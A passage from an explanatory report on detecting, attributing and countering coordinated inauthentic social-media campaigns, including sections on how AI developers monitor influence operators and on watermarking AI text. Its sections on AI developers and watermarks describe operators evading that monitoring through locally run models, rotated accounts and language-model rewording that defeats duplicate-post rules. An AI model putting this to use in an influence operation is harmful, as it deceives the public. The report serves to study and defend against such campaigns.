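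| How confident is the attribution? | Whether separate public clues agree | Whether private records support those clues |

The order matters because there is no point in asking which government runs the accounts if the angling club does.

### Is the similarity beyond chance?

Answering this requires a fair comparison, but Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their randomized baseline may itself contain the campaign. A campaign that produces much of the data can therefore partly hide itself. If 900 of the 1,000 accounts using a slogan belong to one network, for example, the slogan counts as popular, and sharing it looks less surprising than it should.

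Pantè and colleagues also had to allow for how active each account was. To measure how suspicious it is that an account keeps reposting or answering a particular group, they used this score:

Suspiciousness = (interactions with the group ÷ all the account's interactions) × (interactions with the group ÷ the group's original posts)

Suppose a group has published 100 posts. A quiet account makes 20 reposts, 10 of them from the group, so its score is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. A busy account also reposts the group 10 times, but out of 1,000 reposts, so its score is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001.

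The quiet account's score is fifty times as high, but the account could still belong to a loyal reader, so the comparison with ordinary users was necessary. Pantè and colleagues chose these users by hashtag, and they warn that this can make the comparison group too broad or too narrow. If the group includes everyone in the country who posts about water, for example, people who live beside the reservoir will appear to be coordinating.

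### Is there an innocent common cause?

Share buttons on news websites may cause false positives because they fill in the text of a post, according to *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020). The gun-control app in the 2018 midterm study had a similar effect, and a charity's email to its members could too.

An investigator can test this kind of explanation. If a share button caused the match, the matching posts should contain the button's text, and the accounts should have little else in common. When the investigator removes those posts and repeats the comparison, the accounts should no longer cluster together. If the fifty accounts still look alike, the button doesn't fully explain their similarity.

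It is normal for an account to share a headline, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation when a dozen supposedly separate websites publish the same headline and text at the same time.

Innocent people can also end up in a cluster whose core accounts are deceptive. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) uses the term "unwitting agents" for sincere activists who help a state's campaign without knowing it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Giglietto's notes on recent research, describes a study of deceptive networks that reached 37 million US Facebook users in 2020, mostly through reshares by accounts outside the networks. Sharing a campaign's material is therefore very weak evidence that somebody belongs to it.

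### Are the identities false?

An anonymous account isn't necessarily deceptive. Someone who posts as "ReservoirRat" with a picture of a rat misleads nobody, because they aren't pretending to be a particular person. But a person who runs fifty such accounts misleads people about how many others share their views.

Outsiders can look for profiles that claim something untrue. *Unmasking the operators*, the European Broadcasting Union's guide for journalists, recommends a reverse image search to find out whether a profile picture is a stock photo or has appeared on accounts that the platform later suspended. It also recommends checking whether many of the accounts were created on the same day or in the same week. Neither check is conclusive, so the guide recommends confirmation from at least two independent sources or methods.

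That caution applies even to the guide's own practice exercise, which has journalists look for accounts that are less than six months old, have fewer than 50 followers and have posted about a hashtag at least ten times in a day. Somebody who joined X last week because the council had closed their swimming lake could easily meet all three conditions.

An account's history can help reveal a false profile. If a supposed lifelong resident of a town posted only about cryptocurrency in another language until last month, the profile is probably false, although the owner could have sold the account or lost control of it. Investigators should save copies of such pages early, because they may disappear when the platform removes the account.

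A platform can often distinguish deceptive coordination from a genuine movement faster by checking login records. If someone uses one phone to log in to thirty accounts, each presented as a different nurse's, most of the nurses are probably invented. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, since everyone in a university library may have the same one.

### Who controls the accounts?

The person typing the posts may work for a company hired by a client, and evidence about one is often little help in identifying the others. For example, full-width punctuation in the posts of the voter personas Graphika described suggests that the typist used a Chinese-language keyboard, but it doesn't show who paid for the posts.

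Reused images can connect a new network with an older one. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) compares AI-generated images from a group of X accounts with images from a Spamouflage network that another organization had already identified. It also reports ten accounts that posted original material and 165 bots that amplified it over a year. The second finding is important because image style alone proves little. Thousands of people can get similar pictures from the same image generator.

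Companies whose services the operators use can see much more. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes people who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of various Americans. They used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and had ChatGPT edit reports about their own work. Even with this evidence, OpenAI said only that the operators "likely" worked for a Chinese company with government clients.

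The work reports are the best of this evidence, because many people outside China also write in Simplified Chinese. But a company with government clients can do other work too, so the reports don't establish that an official ordered the posts about data centers. Platforms had the same problem, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Internet addresses and login patterns might make Twitter confident that somebody was running a network from China, but Twitter couldn't always tell who it was or whether the government was directing it.

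In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) try to infer who commissioned a campaign from its scale, how elaborate it is and how well it is disguised. They split each of these features into two levels, which gives eight types of campaign, and consider what sort of client would commission each type.

This could help an investigator decide where to look first, but is too indirect to identify anybody. Besides the state campaigns, the Weizenbaum Institute, where Thiele works, mentions campaigns that manipulated cryptocurrencies or lobbied for a coal mine. A large, well-disguised campaign about energy could come from a government or a mining company.

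### How confident is the attribution?

Uncertainty builds up because each conclusion depends on the ones before it. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the fifty accounts are working together. If they are, the investigator is 90% sure that their identities are false. If that is also true, there is an 80% chance that a particular company runs them, and if it does, a 70% chance that a government hired it. The probability that the whole story is right is:

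0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

So the government is slightly more likely than not to be uninvolved in the way described, even though every step seemed fairly convincing. Investigators rarely have exact percentages, but they can choose words that don't go beyond the last thing they established:

| Wording | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | More overlap than a fair comparison predicts | "These accounts share the same articles far more often than other local users do." |
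| Coordinated | Evidence of joint action, with shared news and share buttons ruled out | "They repeatedly publish the same new text within seconds of each other." |
| Inauthentic | Evidence that they mislead people about who or how many they are | "Forty of the fifty residents have stolen photos." |
| Possibly or likely linked | Evidence that points to an operator but leaves other explanations open | "The company likely runs the accounts, because its website uses the same images." |
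| Attributed | Several independent kinds of evidence that identify the operator | "Payments, devices and internal documents all lead to the company." |

Organizations use these words differently, so a report should define them. It should also name the operator precisely. In testimony to Canadian lawmakers, published on openparliament.ca, a Meta representative said that the company had attributed Spamouflage to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". That is a strong finding, but it is narrower than attributing the campaign to China as a whole.

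### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" in the United States, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Their share of the bot farm was:

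200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

X illustrated the announcement with screenshots of posts that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, including a cartoon about ratepayers paying the bill. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X didn't list the accounts or explain what the other 199,800 were posting about. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* added that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or the posts' reach. TechRadar's full headline still said that the accounts had been posting "to thousands of followers".

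Engadget also noticed that the illustrations in X's examples had appeared in OpenAI's June report. This match is decent support for the Chinese connection, since OpenAI had seen how the operators worked. But X may have found the accounts by searching for OpenAI's examples, so the two discoveries may not be independent.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University used the screenshots to find some of the posts. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

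Linvill's conclusion that "no real humans" saw the posts goes slightly too far, because people can see a post without reacting to it, and a search for one hashtag would miss any posts without it. The campaign's audience must still have been tiny compared with that of X's announcement, which had 3.2 million views by September 1. Far more people probably saw the cartoons because of X's announcement than through the bots' posts.

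Some commentators treated the announcement as an explanation for opposition to data centers in general. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that the negative sentiment "started with China" and told people not to "succumb to the PsyOp", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, said that foreign psychological operations to divide Americans had "been working", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz agreed. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* put the 200 accounts "at the center" of the operation, although X had said only that they were part of it.

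The evidence doesn't support the claim that China is fueling American opposition to data centers. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) is much more cautious than its headline. It reports that 61% of Americans surveyed in early August opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. All the posts Linvill found were from January, before the first survey, so they are a poor explanation for the later increase. Linvill had already said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), published in June, that his team hadn't "found much" of a coordinated Chinese effort on the subject.

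A bigger campaign wouldn't have justified the conclusion either, because a woman in Ohio whose electricity bill had risen would still be paying more even if a million fake accounts complained about prices too. A campaign can also promote a publisher's work without the publisher's involvement. One of X's examples involved an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news website. Its publisher told the Free Beacon that the site had no relationship with the accounts and couldn't control who shared its articles.

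Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centers, as Axios noted. This gives the company a reason to draw attention to 0.1% of a bot farm, which is a good reason to want evidence that someone without a stake can check. The accounts may still have been fake, and removing fake accounts is sensible even if nobody reads their posts.

Twitter used to provide more of it. In October 2022, the day before Musk took over, the company gave outside researchers the posts of six networks it had linked to China and Iran. DiResta, whose team at Stanford analyzed them, reports that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or about 84%, got no likes. Her career depended on this kind of access, so she isn't a neutral judge of whether platforms should grant it. Still, nobody outside X can do the same calculation for the 200,000 accounts.

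### Activists, fans, volunteers and influencers

Real people can meet some but not all of the conditions for a deceptive campaign. Activists often hand out slogans and agree on a time to post, and they may hide their names because they are afraid. Giglietto describes research showing that coordinated activity during the 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions supported both the protesters' mobilization and its repression. Similar behavior can therefore come from people with opposite aims, and asking them to prove who they are could endanger the protesters.

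Fans' use of automation is harder to judge. According to a recent study described in Giglietto's notes, "botting" is often part of participatory culture (something a community does together) rather than manipulation. A fan who runs five extra accounts for a favorite singer may well see it as harmless fun. But anyone who counts each account as a separate fan will still get a wrong number, so the motive affects how serious the deception is more than whether it happened.

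Party volunteers may deceive people about whether their posts are spontaneous. A volunteer who posts the party's text under a profile that mentions the party isn't hiding anything. If the party asks the same person to pose as an undecided neighbor, the name and photo may be real, but the claim to be undecided is false. *Beyond detection* (2026) examines how Serbia's ruling party, the SNS, imitates authentic support. Giglietto describes the SNS's approach as decentralized, which helps it escape methods designed to find a central bot farm. In such cases, an instruction from the party would be much better evidence than the similarity of the posts.

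Paid influencers may use their own names and faces and still mislead people by presenting an advertisement as their opinion. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) treats astroturfing as a continuum and looks at both profiles that seem authentic and messages that seem sincere. An influencer with a hidden sponsor has a real profile but possibly an insincere message, so checking photos, devices and logins would reveal nothing wrong. A contract or payment record would be more useful evidence, but the platform may not have one if the money changed hands elsewhere.

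### The dispute over "inauthentic"

The best argument for Meta's approach is that a platform can enforce a rule about behavior without deciding which side of a debate is right. Giglietto's notes include a comparison of coordinated networks during the pandemic, in which the same methods found denser anti-vaccine networks in the United Kingdom and denser pro-vaccine ones in the United States. Someone who looked only for anti-vaccine messages would have missed the pro-vaccine networks.

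A fair investigator would reach the same finding from the same evidence if the fifty reservoir accounts had praised the council instead of attacking it.

Critics reply that "inauthentic" is vague enough for a platform to apply it as it likes. *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom*, a study of 181 company posts from 2016 to early 2021, argues that Meta kept terms such as "coordinated inauthentic behavior" strategically ambiguous, and that regulators in the European Union and Australia then began using them. It also argues that Meta presented the problem as coming from outside the company and itself as the one to solve it. In Giglietto's reading, this framing diverts attention from the platform's design and from highly partisan but genuine accounts.

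Discretion can also make enforcement too weak. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that Meta has narrowed its definition over time, which allows activities it once treated as violations to stay on the platform. Meta could therefore remove fewer networks because its rule has changed, even if people's behaviour has not.

Thiele and colleagues object that the term confuses inauthenticity with the intent to manipulate, which they consider the real problem. They add that inauthenticity is a poor test on platforms where almost everyone uses a pseudonym. The criticism is fair, but intent is at least as hard to observe as identity, and a platform that had to judge intent might end up with more discretion.

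Temmermans, Coppens and colleagues (2026) prefer the broader term "misrepresentation", which covers coordinated behavior that distorts how visible or popular something seems, even if the content is true. The term is useful because investigators who apply it have to specify what was misrepresented. For example, a man who uses fifty accounts to oppose a closure misrepresents how many people oppose it, and an undisclosed sponsor misrepresents an advertisement as an opinion. But the term could also cover a fan club's hashtag day, since an hour of organized posting can make a singer seem more popular than usual.

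Another proposal is to combine the search for coordination with software that detects propaganda. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) reports that this gives some insight into which groups are harmful or inauthentic. It could help an analyst with hundreds of clusters decide which to read first. However, the result then depends on what people say, which a rule about behavior is meant to avoid.

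A platform that labels accounts "inauthentic" can limit its own discretion by publishing the facts behind the label. Outsiders need a specific claim to check, such as that forty accounts used other people's photos. Publishing the evidence is hardest when it consists of login and device records, because disclosing them could expose innocent users and show operators how the platform caught them.

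## What platforms do about coordinated campaigns, and how well it works

Once a platform has evidence that a group of accounts is deceptive, it has to decide which rule the accounts broke and how to respond. It might show their posts to fewer people or remove the whole network. Platforms publish figures on what they removed, but it is hard to tell how well these measures work because nobody has figures on what the platforms missed.

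### What the rules prohibit

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers deception by networks of fake accounts, pages or groups under the same control, including coordinated inauthentic behavior. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) explains that violations short of coordinated inauthentic behavior mostly involve efforts to spread content further. A business that secretly runs fifty pages to boost its own posts could therefore break the rules without using fake personas. Meta also prohibits advertisers from using fake accounts to deceive people about the "origin, popularity, or purpose" of their content.

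X has more detailed rules about the posts themselves, banning disruptive bulk or duplicate posting, excessive unrelated hashtags, and using trending hashtags "with an intent to subvert or manipulate a conversation". Read literally, the last rule would cover the pro-Ukrainian users who hijacked #IStandWithPutin, even if they were sincere and used their own names.

X's *Developer Agreement* lets programs post scheduled news or a website's latest articles, but not identical content from several accounts. A newspaper might therefore break the rule if its sports and politics accounts automatically post the same headline.

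In May 2022, Twitter banned users from duplicating existing text, whether alone or "in concert with other accounts", according to Saliou (2022) in *Twitter bans duplicated tweets*. Saliou writes that the rule could have limited the astroturfing by Éric Zemmour's team in that year's French presidential election. X later merged its rules on spam and impersonation into one policy without changing the wording, according to its *California Terms of Service Report*.

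A ban on duplicate posts is poorly suited to stopping coordinated campaigns. Fans who paste the same message break the rule even if they all mean what they post, while a campaign that uses a language model to reword every post doesn't. X can still act against such a campaign under its broader ban on manipulating how people discover content, but it needs evidence of manipulation, which a duplicate post alone doesn't provide.

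TikTok's Community Guidelines ban covert influence operations, spam and fake engagement, such as bought likes and followers, and require users to label realistic AI-generated content. Parler's guidelines were much looser when it came back online in 2021. They rested on two principles: Parler wouldn't knowingly let people use the site for unlawful acts, and it considered spam and bots a nuisance. Neither principle clearly covers a fake newsroom like NAEBC, which a few people could have run by hand.

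### From limiting reach to removing networks

The mildest response is to show the posts to fewer people. In 2024, X was limiting the visibility of "copypasta", and its *About rules and best practices with account behaviors* says X may filter accounts out of search results. Meta reduces the distribution of accounts that repeatedly share certain kinds of misinformation, although that rule is about content rather than coordination. If the platform is wrong, limiting reach does less damage than a suspension. But users may not notice that their reach is limited, in which case they can't appeal.

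A platform can also keep a topic off its trending list, either by excluding the topic or by ignoring suspicious accounts when it counts posts. The invented slogan went from 5 posts an hour to 1,000, which gave it a score of 200. If 990 of those posts came from a suspected network, ignoring them would leave 10 posts and a score of 2. That is still higher than the football club's 1.1, so the platform would also need to require a minimum number of posts. Excluding the slogan is simpler, but the slogan would then stay off the list even if thousands of real people started using it later.

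A challenge requires the user to show that a person controls the account, for example by confirming a phone number. In 2019, Twitter was challenging 8 to 10 million accounts a week. Challenges work fairly well with an imprecise detector. If a method flags 800 accounts and half are innocent, suspending all 800 silences 400 people, while challenging them wastes a few minutes of each person's time.

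Removing a whole network takes more investigation, because the platform has to work out which accounts belong to it. Anything it misses can help the operators rebuild, so Meta uses software and human investigators to keep looking for accounts connected to networks it has already removed.

The Russian campaign Doppelganger shows why this is necessary. Its daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026 and resumed in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. Meta found and removed this material before the vote, but organizations linked to Doppelganger were also running several smaller campaigns in other styles. Meta concluded that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

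Replacement accounts are also easy to stockpile. While investigating fraud, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use once they were older and looked more trustworthy. A filter that analyzes posts can't catch accounts like these, because they have hardly any.

### Meta's assessment of its own defenses

Every coordinated network in Meta's August 2026 report used some generative AI that the company could identify. Some operators used it only to make profile photos, while others automated most of their production. Meta says it still found the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even with AI.

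This is plausible, since account details also exposed the PromptPasta network. But Meta is judging its own work, and it can only count the networks it found. Suppose it removed 12 networks in six months. That would be nearly all of them if 13 existed, but only a fifth if there were 60. In either case, Meta could truthfully say that behavioral signals had exposed every network in its report.

At least one of Meta's investigations, into the promoters of the Burke Institute, followed a tip from OpenAI. Such tips could help Meta estimate how many networks it misses. If other organizations independently reported ten networks and Meta was already investigating seven of them, Meta could estimate that it finds about 70% of networks. That estimate would be too high if everyone tended to find the same careless operators, but it would still be more informative than a list of the networks Meta has found.

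Meta's totals have a similar problem. It has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China since it began reporting, but those figures depend on where its investigators looked as well as on how active each country's operators were. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta says it removed over 11 million ads from Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025. That number can rise because detection improved or because abuse got worse.

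Meta doesn't expect its advantage to last forever. In August, it said it hadn't yet seen the people it investigates use AI agents extensively, but that its defenses had to be ready for such use.

### Buying fake engagement as a test

You can measure what a platform misses if you know in advance which activity is fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to make this measurement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its sixth test, which ran from September to November 2025.

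The researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten sellers to promote them. For €252 they received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, which is about a quarter of a cent each. (Their summary gives the same €252 for a separate advertising test, so the exact price is a bit uncertain.) They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity and checked how many survived:

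| Platform | Average price of a fake account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Engagement left in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 cents | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 79% | 93% |
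| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 68% or 83% | Nearly 100% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok, so it isn't clear how much the platform improved. The other platforms clearly did better than in 2024. On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from about 13%. Without VKontakte, the average is about 43%.

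Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its likes, so a post's like count can still mislead people afterward. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement, and Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but left all of the engagement.

The test measures recall, not precision. VKontakte could have reached 96% by deleting accounts so aggressively that it also removed many real users, and the researchers had no way to check this. They also treat a high price as a sign of strong defenses, but price is an imperfect measure. Accounts on X were among the cheapest even though X removed 82% of them. Sellers may charge less for accounts that won't last.

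The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms five weeks after the purchase. Facebook removed the largest share, nearly a quarter, within five days, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. This comparison disadvantages platforms that had already removed most of the fakes, because the remaining accounts were presumably the hardest for their software to detect.

TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings, and it pointed to its improved removal rate. After the researchers gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity on them, but similar activity stayed up on posts they hadn't shared. TikTok could evidently remove fake activity once someone reported it, but its routine checks had missed it. A platform's response to examples in a news story is therefore a poor guide to how it treats other posts.

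In the advertising test, the researchers spent €130 on ads from fake accounts and got 206,234 views, or roughly 1,600 per euro. These views are probably more worrying than the cheap likes, because the platforms' own advertising systems delivered the ads, so many of the viewers were probably real people. The researchers also ordered fake comments on the ads. Instagram received more than three times as many as they had paid for, X about a quarter of the order, YouTube about a fifth, and Facebook almost none. TikTok, which had removed the smallest share of fake accounts, blocked all the fake comments.

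Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the ten payments but could reliably trace only four, because the others passed through services that pool their customers' cryptocurrency. One seller, probably in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, or about $390 per payment. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, or about $95 each. The totals are minimums, since a seller can use several addresses, but the figures suggest a business with many small customers.

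Most of the other material these fake accounts promoted was advertising or cryptocurrency scams. Some also followed or shared content praising China's military, but this doesn't show that China paid them, because a seller's accounts may follow popular pages just to look normal.

The test covers the cheap end of the market. A covert political network may use older accounts and more careful personas, which would be harder to find, but it may also get more attention from a platform's investigators. Cyabra, a company that sells detection software, contributed an analysis of these newer accounts, which it says use fewer hashtags and tend to comment under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people are already reading. Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland as inauthentic. The true share was unknown, so the 22% is weaker evidence than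 the survival rates in the table.

### What AI developers can see

A social network usually finds a campaign after its posts have gone up. An AI developer can sometimes find it earlier, because operators ask chatbots to help plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material. Anthropic says this often lets it stop an operation before it launches.

The requests that operators send to a chatbot can reveal much more about a campaign than the posts do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and had it extract lists of usernames. A complaint about an electricity bill that looks normal on X looks suspicious if the person who requested it also asked for the same complaint in the voices of a nurse, a farmer and a retired teacher. OpenAI (2025) therefore looks for patterns in a user's behavior instead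 of judging each request in isolation.

A chatbot can also refuse to help, but that may not stop the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now the prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

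OpenAI's investigators followed a hashtag in the status report to a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The related YouTube videos they found had at most four views. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. This claim is useful evidence about platform enforcement because it comes from someone working on the campaign, who had no reason to flatter the platforms. However, the user might have exaggerated the removals to excuse poor results to a boss.

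The same user described using the platforms' rules against critics of the Chinese government. Operators claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. X had restricted his account by November 29, 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the reports were the cause. This tactic complicates the NATO center's finding that platforms removed few of the accounts it reported, because a platform that removed every reported account would do better on that test but would also make it very easy to silence someone.

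When operators run an AI model on their own computers, their requests never reach its developer, which therefore can't monitor them or ban an account. The Chinese user's reports mentioned local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Operators can also switch companies or accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' tools to make videos. The man behind the fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

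Even operators who use a developer's model may use it for only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a fake research center that Russians used to influence politics in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of the center's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Banning the ChatGPT accounts took away one of the operators' tools but left the center's employees and publications in place.

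### Watermarks

Developers could also mark the text their models write so others can recognize it. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has imposed new transparency duties for AI-generated content. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to comply by putting a pattern into Claude's text that a secret key can reveal. Companies must also offer public detection tools, but only some offered them by September.

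A simplified watermark shows why this works better on articles than on posts. Suppose the secret key splits the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model prefers the first group. Ordinary text would use words from that group about 50% of the time, and marked text perhaps 75% of the time. The detector counts the preferred words and flags a text if there are enough of them:

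| Length | Flagged if it has at least | Marked texts caught | Ordinary texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 22 preferred words | 67% | 0.8% |
| 300 words | 200 preferred words | More than 99.9% | Almost none |

A false-positive rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 false alarms in a million ordinary posts. Combining many posts from one account would make detection more accurate, as it does with other detectors of AI text, but operators who run their own models don't have to add a watermark.

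### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess whether their services create serious risks to elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automation. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

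The law doesn't set the share of fake accounts a platform has to remove. A regulator therefore can't declare the 4% that TikTok removed in the NATO center's test illegal on that basis alone. The regulator has to show that the company's assessment or its countermeasures were inadequate, which takes much longer.

In December 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over possible coordinated manipulation around Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court had just annulled. A year later, the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading paid checkmarks, an inadequate ad archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission was also investigating how X dealt with information manipulation, but the fine didn't cover that part of the case.

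Twitter used to give the checkmarks to accounts whose owners it had verified. X sold them without a meaningful identity check, so a fake account posing as a voter could look more trustworthy than a real voter without a checkmark.

The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to EU DisinfoLab, so OpenAI has to assess and reduce risks from the service. But the designation is based on people using ChatGPT to search, not on operators using it to write posts.

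### Researchers' access to data

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask the largest platforms for public data or, since October 2025, apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. The second route could eventually give outsiders some of the evidence that only platforms hold, such as records of deleted posts. But applicants must be affiliated with a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so somebody studying a campaign aimed only at Kenyans may not qualify.

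In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome access procedures that often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

Some of this access replaces access that platforms used to give researchers voluntarily. Twitter let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. X ended that in 2023, and the reported price of large-scale access started at $42,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms.

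Meta also publishes its findings less often than it used to. According to its own lists of reports, it published monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior for most of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly threat reports. By May 2026, it had switched to semiannual reports. It still shares technical indicators, such as the web addresses a network used, so that other investigators can look for the same operators elsewhere.

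Web addresses can't replace the posts, though. Many tests of detection methods relied on campaign posts that Twitter released, and those releases ended around the time Musk bought the company in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. To test whether the same methods work on campaigns that use language models, researchers would need posts from the networks that platforms are removing now.
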